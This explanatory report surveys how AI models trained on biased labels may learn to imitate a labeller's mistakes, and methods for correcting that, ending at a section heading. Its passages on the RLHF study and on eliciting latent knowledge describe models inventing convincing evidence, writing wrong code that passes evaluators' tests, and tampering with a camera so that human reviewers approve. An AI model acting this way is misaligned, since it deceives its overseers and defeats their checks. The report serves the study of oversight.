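# Learning what a labeller meant from biased labels, and how consistency requirements may help

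## What a model can learn from biased labels

Supervised training fits a model to labelled examples. The training program shows the model an input, such as an exam question with a proposed solution, and compares the model's output with a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". It then adjusts the model's parameters so that output and label agree more often. The labels come from a labeller, which may be a person or a weaker model. The procedure does not check whether the labels are correct, so where the labeller was wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong output as strongly as it would have pushed towards the right one.

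How much damage labelling mistakes do depends on whether they are random or systematic. A random error does not depend on any feature of the problem, as when a labeller's finger slips on a random one in ten answers. A systematic error, or bias, is one the labeller makes predictably on a certain kind of problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of people who judge a model's code by reading it and cannot tell how it will run. They will tend to approve broken code that reads well.

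Repeating a question reduces random error, because the mistakes average out, but it doesn't reduce bias. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) models the human judge as a function that returns a somewhat random answer to each question. A procedure that consults the judge often enough can correct for the randomness. If the judge is systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to find different questions to ask.

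### Two models that fit the same labels

Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect and gets 900 of them right. The other 100 are wrong answers written in a confident tone, which the labeller marks as correct. Training on these labels could produce either of two quite different models. One learns to judge whether an answer is correct, which is what the labeller was trying to report. This is the intended generalisation, and it matches 900 of the labels. The other learns to predict the labeller's marks, including the mistakes. This is labeller imitation, and it matches all 1,000. Training favours imitation because it rewards agreement with the labels.

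The usual training penalty, which measures this advantage, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. A model that tracks only the truth does best by giving 90% probability to the label that matches the truth, which makes its average penalty −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. The imitator's penalty can approach zero. More labels from the same labeller do not help. With 10,000 labels, the truthful model disagrees with 1,000, and the imitator's advantage in total penalty is ten times as large as with 1,000 labels.

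If the same 100 mistakes were scattered at random, a large model could still memorise them, but that would not help it with new answers, where no feature predicts the next mistake. On a new batch of 1,000, the best prediction of the labeller's label is the correct label, and it will match about 900 times. When errors are random at this rate, the model that best predicts the labeller is also the one that best predicts the truth, but when errors are systematic, the two models differ.

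### When every label is right

The problem has a second form, which involves no bad labels at all. Suppose the 1,000 training answers are all easy ones and the labeller judges every one correctly. The same labeller would fall for confident wrong answers to harder questions, but the training set contains none. Both models now match 1,000 labels out of 1,000 and incur the same penalty. The data cannot choose between them. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as what the model already represents before it sees a label and which rule is simpler for the network to compute. The difference appears only later, on the hard questions, where the labeller is no longer able to notice it. (Work on eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of a later section, names the two possibilities the direct translator and the human simulator.)

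Finding and removing the 100 bad labels would help with the first form, but the second form has no bad labels to remove. A developer who fixes the first by discarding every question on which the labeller might be fooled then faces the second, because both models fit the remaining easy, correctly labelled questions equally well.

A preference for simple rules in training may give some protection against learning the labeller's errors. "Answer correctly" looks like a simpler rule than "work out what this person would believe, then say that". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, reports that many optimists rely on something like this. They expect to find a strategy that leads sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the training objective. Christiano had mostly avoided the naive strategy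 himself because he feared it would teach models to say what a person would believe, and he proposed looking for the simplest case in which the intended generalisation is hard to get. Simplicity is weak protection in the first form of the problem, because "approve if correct or confident" is only slightly longer than "approve if correct" and matches 100 more labels.

### How people err when they check a model's answers

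Little of this would matter in practice if human mistakes were mostly random. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how people without specialist knowledge judge a capable model's answers. The study recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For every question, they stated a probability for each option, read an answer with an explanation from the language model GPT-4, and stated the probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final verdict. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received six research questions for each answer, which GPT-4 had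 written to help them check it.

The group with the research questions ended at 73% accuracy and the group without them at 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. A participant who copied GPT-4's answer 48 times and did no research would have scored 75%.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose again after the 20 minutes of searching, even on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Their written comments suggest this was because many had found nothing that specifically contradicted the answer and counted that in its favour. Specialists judged that only 39% of the extra research questions for the 12 wrong answers would steer a non-expert towards the truth.

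A lack of financial incentive does not seem to have been the obstacle. Recchia and colleagues ran the study in two waves, according to a 2025 extended version of the paper. The first wave paid $17.50 a question whatever the result, and the second added $15 for a correct answer. The two groups in the second wave scored 75% and 74%, still no better than copying.

These mistakes fall on wrong answers that sound right and that a layperson cannot refute in 20 minutes, which is the sort of regularity a model could learn. The judgments still carried some information about which answers were right, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges, or with stronger procedures than the simple ones they tried. They did not train a model on these verdicts, so the study shows that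 the labels are biased but not how that bias would affect a trained model.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first uses supervised training to teach a reward model to predict human approval. It then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. If the reward model has learned to imitate the labeller, the language model is rewarded for outputs that the labeller would wrongly approve.

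The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The story task had two versions, one with a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments and one with a general reward model fitted to people's preferences between chatbot replies. There was too little human data for programming, so the reward was designed to imitate evaluators in a pilot, who had tried two or three simple tests. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Then 35 evaluators judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

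| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three settings. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the training signal instead, it did rise, and the models misled people far less often. The researchers also read through the outputs and found that before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. The incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator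 wrote.

The story results should carry much less weight. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story. The language model received only the opening, about 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text that averaged about 5,000. They estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they repeated the original training with the general reward model, the resulting model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

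Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the story short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting with corrections, and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problem statements cut short, and they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

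*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the critics' post on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's group. The group says that RLHF software commonly cuts long inputs, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates a person who has no time to read it. The second point fairly describes the labeller. A judge without the story can assess only plausibility, and the model's answers did become more plausible. But the language model mostly lacked the story too, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case that matters most here, in which the model could work out the right answer and the labeller could not.

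There is still a general reason to expect trouble from training against a fallible judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents to do safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Errors that reviewers notice lose reward and become rarer, while the others remain. If so, bias in the labels would get worse as training goes on, though the argument includes no measurement of how much.

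### Rules that need no answer key

If the labels cannot be trusted, separating the truth from the labeller's opinion requires another source of information. One candidate is a consistency requirement, a rule relating a model's answers to one another that can be checked without knowing the right answers. For instance, a model that answers yes to both "Is 7,919 prime?" and "Can 7,919 be written as a product of two smaller whole numbers?" must have made a mistake, even if we don't know which answer is wrong.

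Consistency checks are appealing because they can be applied even where human knowledge runs out. A labeller who cannot judge a proof can still notice that a model accepts it in one wording and rejects it in another, and software can repeat this comparison a million times. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists consistency training among its research topics as a way to align models without human labels.

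People already use consistency checks informally when they question a model. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an older model, GPT-3.5, about four problems each. In 72 cases, the person reached the right answer even though the model had given a wrong one when asked directly beforehand. In 40 of those, the person had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together by probing it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model whose wrong beliefs are consistent with one another, and the arguments for wrong answers in Wen's story task did become more coherent. Wrong answers that agree with one another pass a consistency check, so how much the check can correct depends on whether the mistakes conflict with each other or with right answers.

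Labels alone do not reveal which of their regularities come from the world and which from the labeller, so every method in this field needs an assumption about the labeller's errors to tell them apart. Some proposals state this assumption explicitly. UK AISI, for example, considers a debate between two AI systems before a human judge and assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though it is not known which ones. The system arguing against a claim may change the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, so the claim wins only if some argument for it survives any errors of that extent. The labeller of the 1,000 answers satisfies this assumption with ε at 10%. But ε is defined over a particular set of questions, and trained debaters may bring the judge very unusual ones, so a labeller who is wrong about a tenth of ordinary answers could be wrong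 about nearly all the answers that a trained system chooses to present.

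## Modelling the labeller's mistakes in order to remove them

The most direct way to use an assumption about the labeller's errors is to model how a person's wishes and beliefs lead to what they say and do, errors included. The developer then uses the model to infer those wishes and beliefs from the person's behaviour. Much of this work is about choices rather than labels and is called inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function, a score for how much someone values each outcome, from their actions. The same reasoning applies to labels because marking an answer "correct" is also an action.

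The usual model assumes that people pick the best option, apart from random noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats every lapse as noise may predict this person's behaviour well and still infer that they want to smoke.

### A walk past the donut store

In one example, a simulated person called Alice crosses a small grid of streets to find lunch. She takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same store is closer to where she started, so if she had wanted donuts all along, she should have gone to that one.

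Hyperbolic discounting, a known bias, can explain the walk. A person with this bias divides the value of a future reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Such a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

Suppose donuts are worth 10 to Alice and the cafe 18, with *k* = 1 and one unit of delay for each step. At the start, the first donut store is three steps away and worth 10/4 = 2.5, while the cafe is six steps away and worth 18/7, or about 2.57, so she heads for the cafe. Three steps later the cafe is worth 18/4 = 4.5, but the second donut store is now one step away and worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes in. With these distances, only a cafe value between 17.5 and 20 produces this walk. She would go straight to the first donut store if the value were lower, and would walk past the second if it were higher.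 Her detour therefore shows that she values the cafe more than the donuts, and roughly by how much.

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive, because she plans as if her later self will share her present preferences. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around it. For each of many possible agents, their program computes the probability that the agent would take the observed walk, and multiplies it by the agent's prior probability. The agents differ in their values, beliefs, impatience, level of noise and type (naive, sophisticated or without discounting).

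In another example, the data are three lunches, two at a donut store and one at the cafe. A model without the bias infers a preference for donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because the route to the cafe looks like a deliberate detour to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) also chose the cafe, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. This comparison also measures agreement with human intuition, not whether the inference is right, and the researchers want a better test.

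Allowing for more kinds of error makes more explanations fit a person's behaviour. If someone takes a longer route that passes a closed noodle shop, they may have been avoiding the donuts on the shorter route, or they may have been walking to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

### Why behaviour cannot separate errors from wishes

Christiano makes the general objection in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this version of the problem far from solved. The standard way to improve a model is to make it predict better, but a perfect predictor of human behaviour only reproduces that behaviour. In the case of the 1,000 labelled answers, the best predictor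 is the imitator. To do better than the person, a system has to discard parts of the behaviour, and only the error model specifies which parts, so if the error model is wrong, the result will be wrong too.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is nearly right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company.

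Armstrong and Mindermann make the objection precise with a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and a pair fits if *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function has a planner that fits, namely one that ignores the reward and always produces π. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows π perfectly.

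The table applies their constructions to a labeller who approves correct answers and also confident wrong ones.

| Planner and reward | What the labeller values | How the labeller acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable pair (*p*, *R*) | Marking answers correctly | Well, except that a confident tone misleads them |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Gives these marks regardless |
| Greedy planner, reward for each mark given | Giving exactly these marks | Perfectly |
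| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for each mark given | Avoiding exactly these marks | Always does the worst thing by their own standard |
| The reasonable pair negated (−*p*, −*R*) | Marking answers incorrectly | Works against their own aim, and a confident tone misleads them |

All five rows predict the same mark for every answer, but a system built to serve the labeller's values would behave very differently under each. On the greedy reading, the labeller wanted the mistakes, so the system should reproduce them. On the negated reading, it should give wrong answers.

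A preference for simplicity cannot rule out the indifferent, greedy, anti-greedy or negated pairs in favour of the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given the shortest pair that fits, a few extra lines of code can apply its planner to its reward to get π, and a few more can build the indifferent planner from π and attach a reward of zero. The indifferent pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. The same argument covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and negating the reasonable pair adds only two minus signs.

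The argument depends on using a programming language in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language specifically to give the right pair the shortest code, but they would have to know the right pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against the reasonable pair. A reasonable pair must include the size of every bias and explain differences between them, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

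Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a prior belief that doesn't come from observation, about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they presumably share such assumptions. The theorem applies to an observer who has only behaviour to go on. Labels on factual questions provide more information, since whether an answer is marked correct depends on the world as well as on the labeller.

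### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) studied how much one would have to assume to learn the biases instead of writing them down. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and outputting behaviour. Once the network imitates a person's planning, the same training procedure can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the output matches what the person did.

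They needed two assumptions to get around the theorem. The first was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone still permits the negated reading, so they also assumed either that the researcher knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To use the assumption of near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then let it adapt to the real data.

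The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. Some demonstrators were naive or sophisticated discounters like those of Evans and colleagues, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Half of the 12 also acted with random noise. Shah and colleagues gave each inferred reward to an optimal planner and measured what share of the maximum true reward the planner collected. They also measured how well each method predicted a demonstrator's moves on new grids.

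| Method | True reward collected, average of 12 demonstrators | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and reward together, with no starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

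The last row illustrates Christiano's objection. Without the assumption of near-optimality, the method predicted the demonstrator's moves best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

Learning the bias did beat assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was an imprecise planner, and this cost more than the learning gained. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning algorithm that treats every demonstrator as close to optimal. It collected 98.1% of the reward for the optimal demonstrator, and did better than both learning methods on all five biased demonstrators without noise. With noise it was fragile, and its score fell to about 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators. Their conclusion was that systems would need a mixture of learning and known facts about human bias, at least for the foreseeable future. No people took part, and the simulated biases were all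 mild enough for "close to optimal" to be a fair description. (AI agents have since found a learned error model of another kind, which the section on automated search describes.)

### Using a known fact about the correct labels

A developer who cannot describe how the labeller thinks may still know something about the correct labels as a whole. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a fairness constraint, such as the rule that a classifier should approve applicants from a protected group at the same rate as everyone else. They assume that the correct labels obey the constraint. The labeller breaks it by some amount, but otherwise stays as close to the correct labels as possible. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

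This fixes the form of the bias. If *c*(*x*, *y*) expresses how giving label *y* to case *x* counts towards the constraint, then

P(correct label is *y*) ∝ P(observed label is *y*) × exp(λ*c*(*x*, *y*)),

where the single number λ sets the strength of the correction. The labels themselves stay as they are. The training program multiplies each example's penalty by a weight built from the exponential term, and Jiang and Nachum prove that this amounts to training on the correct labels, though with some kinds of case counting more than they did before.

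Suppose that half of a group's applicants deserve approval and a biased labeller approves a third of them. The right weights are 2/3 for the group's approvals and 1/3 for its refusals. Approvals and refusals then carry equal total weight (1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 and 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), so the classifier learns an approval rate of one half. The developer does not need to know λ in advance, because the procedure trains a classifier, checks whether it approves the group too rarely, adjusts λ and trains again.

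Equal approval rates are a consistency requirement in the sense of this report, since anyone can check them without knowing who deserved approval. But the correction depends on the assumption that the correct labels would also give equal approval rates. If the groups differ in the share of people who deserve approval, the correction can add bias to labels that had none.

The correct labels are unknown for most of Jiang and Nachum's fairness datasets, so experiments on them could show that classifiers became fairer by the chosen measure but not that they came closer to the truth. They could test this with handwritten digits, where they relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". A classifier trained on these labels was right on 88.18% of test images. Reweighting raised this to 96.16%, compared with 97.85% for training on the correct labels. The reweighting relied on knowing that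 about 10% of the digits are really twos.

The test is easier than it sounds because the wrong labels, though all wrong in the same direction, are given to images at random. No feature of an image predicts the mistake, so the most likely label for every image is still the correct one. A labeller who misread only sevens with a crossbar would be harder to correct, because the overall rate of twos cannot be used to tell which images are mislabelled.

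### What the evaluator thought they saw

Sometimes a labeller has sound values but is mistaken about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball should count the approval in favour of grasping, not hovering.

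Lang and Forré describe each behaviour with two lists of features, those actually present and those the evaluator believes are present. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature. Their score for a behaviour is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present, while its true value to them is the sum for the features actually present. The developer, who knows both lists and the scores, solves for the values and applies them to the features actually present.

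In an example with two features, "ball grasped" and "ball damaged", the evaluator sees the hovering hand, believes it has grasped an undamaged ball, and gives 5 points. In another video, the evaluator believes the ball is grasped and damaged, and gives 2. Grasping must then be worth 5 and damage −3, so the hovering hand, which did neither, is worth 0. The mistaken score of 5 still helped to determine what the evaluator wanted.

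This can fail if the evaluator's beliefs vary too little. If the evaluator had thought in every video that the ball was both grasped and damaged, the scores would determine only the sum of the two values, so 5 and −3 would fit as well as 4 and −2. Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine every behaviour's worth if the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believes on some occasion. Those beliefs may be false, as long as the developer knows what they are.

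Knowing which features the evaluator believes are present is hard, and knowing the true features may be harder. Lang and Forré note that a model with the single feature "goodness" fits any feedback, but nobody could write it down without already knowing the answer. The same difficulty arises if a feature is "this proof is correct" and no one can check the proof. They therefore relax the requirement that the model be exact, and suggest building an approximate one from a large AI model's internal representations, assuming these can be translated into the evaluator's features. Their work is theoretical, and they have not tested the proposal.

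### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

A developer can also leave the labeller's reasoning alone and ask only which labels look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this to the reward model in RLHF, which learns from comparisons between pairs of responses. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

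P(A over B) = logistic(β × (*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the reward model's score, the logistic function turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably people choose the better response. Developers normally use one β for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability *D* that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and give each comparison its own value, β = logistic(*k*(θ − *D*)). The threshold θ and the steepness *k* are settings. When *D* is high, β is close to zero and the comparison has almost no influence.

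Their recurring example is the Linda problem. People read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and often judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which can't be true. A comparison gets a low β if the labeller chose the impossible answer but keeps a high β if they chose the right one, even though the question is well known for misleading people.

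The experiments used a simulated labeller and questions with known answers from two collections of bias tests. In the main setting, the labeller preferred the biased answer in three comparisons per question and the correct answer in one. On the larger collection, with 2,900 test questions, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with a fixed β lowered that to about 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. With five biased comparisons for each correct one, training with the adjusted β still reached 53.5%. On the smaller collection, the adjusted β clearly beat a fixed β, but its 8.3-point gain over the starting model could be chance, since there were only 21 test questions.

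No fixed β could have helped, because it scales good and bad comparisons alike. With three biased comparisons to every sound one, the formula implies that the reward model favours the correct answer only if the sound comparison's β is more than three times that of the biased ones. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, estimates of 0.2 for the sound comparison and 0.8 for the biased ones give β values of about 0.95 and 0.05, a ratio well above three. Estimates of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.62 and 0.38, a ratio below three, so the reward model favours the biased answer. The method also needs some sound comparisons, because it can reduce a wrong label's influence but cannot reverse the label.

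The method's success therefore depends almost entirely on the judge, the language model that estimates *D*. The adjusted β improved on the fixed one by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's estimates and calculated that the adjusted weights would still do more good than harm. This is only weak evidence about how the method would perform with a judge that makes systematic errors, such as one that shares the labeller's bias.

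The procedure also relied on some known correct answers. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find which biases the judge got backwards, and chose *k* and θ by how well the result separated correct from biased answers on a validation set. The biases came from the psychology literature, and no human labellers took part. The procedure's success is good evidence that recognising a known bias can be enough to undo it, but it can't help with mistakes that nobody has described yet unless the judge happens to notice them.

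### Bounding the errors without describing them

The debate proposal from UK AISI limits the errors to a fraction ε of questions, measured over some distribution μ, without describing what they look like. The opposing debater may overrule the judge on that fraction, but must first fix a rule for which questions those are. Such a rule is far too large to write out, so UK AISI suggests using a frozen copy of the opposing debater instead. For any question, the copy outputs whether it would reject the judge's answer. Drawing questions from μ and counting the rejections shows whether the copy stays within the limit.

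Whether the protocol works then depends on the choice of μ. Suppose μ covers a million questions that people ordinarily face, and ε is 1%, so the judge may be wrong about 10,000 of them. A debate might put only 100 questions to the judge, and all 100 could be among those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong throughout the debate, and the assumption would still hold. The protocol guards against this by letting the opponent rewrite all 100 answers, but then a true claim cannot win either. A commenter on the proposal makes the same point about debates over whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. The questions that bear on any one program are so small a share of all questions of this kind that the opponent could rewrite the answers to all of them.

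The alternative is to let μ be the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. One per cent of 100 questions is one question, so a true claim only has to survive one wrong answer. Developers can also sample this distribution by running the debaters. But this choice requires a much stronger assumption about people. They must be right about 99% of the questions selected by a system that may have learned to select the ones they get wrong, and this must hold again each time further training changes what the debaters ask.

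Measuring ε is difficult for either choice, because many of the questions have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal is to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. This gives some idea of ε if μ is known and the experts do not share the error. Another is to raise ε until the debates stop making progress on the task, then lower it a little. This method sets ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

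## Eliciting latent knowledge: a reporter that tells the truth or says what the labeller would say

Modelling the labeller's errors requires knowing something about the labeller. Another approach starts from the trained model. If a capable model already represents the truth about a question that the labeller gets wrong, the developer may only need to work out how to make the model report what it represents, not what the labeller meant. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem and looks for a case in which each proposed solution would fail. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its internal computation but does not output.

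### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A camera films the room, and an AI system operates machinery to stop robbers, often through sequences of actions too complicated for a person to follow. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such a video.

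Some sequences of actions would replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a theft. The predicted video shows nothing wrong, so people approve the actions. But the predictor had to account for the tampering to predict that video correctly, so something in its internal state must reflect it. The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

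The reporter needs labelled answers to learn from. The developers can get them by letting a weak AI operate the vault, because a person can follow its plans from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, but only in ways that people notice. No one can reliably label the full system's plans, because the video may look the same whether or not the diamond is there. The developers have to hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a reporter trained on the easy cases also answers the hard ones correctly.

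### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the labeller each represent the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by probabilities so that evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The labeller's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "abroad".

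The direct translator is the intended generalisation. It converts the predictor's variables into the labeller's by searching the points in space for the diamond and setting the labeller's variable to match, then answers from that variable. The human simulator is labeller imitation. It uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person would conclude from seeing them.

| What happens | Label for "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
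|---|---|---|---|
| A door locks and the robber leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No |
| The robber clumsily covers the lens with a photograph and takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| The robber alters the camera undetectably and takes the diamond | None | No | Yes |

Training uses only cases like the first three, so no number of labels can distinguish the two reporters. Asking people to label the undetectable theft would not help, because they would answer "yes". Using the human simulator to check plans would bring back the original problem, because undetectable tampering would again earn approval.

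The difficulty remains even if the labellers know more. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the developers ask someone to stage a theft using one of them and then label the result. A reporter that simulates an observer who overlooks that flaw would get the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws would match every label and still miss an attack based on a physical effect that no person understands.

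AI assistants could help people learn about more such effects. But training a network may find regularities with fewer resources than any process that explains them to people. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the fold. Even with assistants, people could then miss regularities that the predictor uses.

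Christiano and colleagues ran no experiments to test these arguments. They describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train a reporter and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training produces a bad one. The breaker does not have to show that the situation is likely, so a proposal that loses the game may still work on real networks.

### How many wrong labels a reporter could survive

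Most of the analysis assumes that every label is right. Systematic errors would favour the human simulator. But if developers found a way to make training prefer the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels equally well, that preference would outweigh a few wrong labels.

Suppose the preference for the direct translator is worth 50 units of training penalty, and the direct translator gives 99% probability to the true answer. Each wrong label then adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to its penalty and almost nothing to the human simulator's. The direct translator still has the lower total penalty after ten wrong labels, but not after eleven. The result depends on the number of wrong labels rather than their share, so a labeller who is wrong one time in ten would use up the margin in about 110 labels.

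Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to keep errors within such a margin. Labellers could penalise an answer only when they can see that another is clearly better, so that the reporter is not penalised for honest answers to doubtful questions. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be wrong, and the labeller could then decline to judge. Developers could also find the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers to disputed questions, and check or discard those labels. Avoiding any error in a billion labels would take an error rate of around one in a billion, which they consider possible with enough care. The laypeople in Recchia's study were wrong about a quarter of the time, though they had to give a verdict on every question.

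### Penalising complexity and computation time

These repairs help only if training already prefers the direct translator. One way to create that preference is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to model how people reason about the whole scene, while the direct translator needs something more like a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human terms, which seems likely to be shorter.

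However, the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor, while the length of the human simulator depends only on people. If the predictor represents a room as solid objects, the dictionary's entry for "person" may be short. The entry is longer if the predictor represents the room as molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. If the predictor is detailed enough, the dictionary could be longer than the human simulator.

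Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so an object with twice as many cells takes twice the space. The human simulator stores only how objects behave, so the space it needs grows more slowly as objects get larger.

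Penalising computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look it up, while the human simulator must reproduce a person's reasoning. But looking something up can be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, and human reasoning may be quick to simulate on questions easy enough for people to label. A larger predictor would then make translation slower without affecting simulation, so the penalty could end up favouring the human simulator.

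To prevent this, the training set would need questions that are hard to answer by simulating a person but easy for a reporter that can look up what happened. An encrypted message would make the simulation hard, but the predictor might not be able to decode it either. Christiano and colleagues do not rule out that someone could build such a training set, and find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

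A variation on the time penalty also counts the parts of the predictor's computation that the reporter uses. A theft happens before any clue to it appears on video, so the direct translator could stop reading the computation early. In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if no one can find out. Once the tampering is done, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain will finish sooner than an honest one.

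### Penalising inconsistent answers

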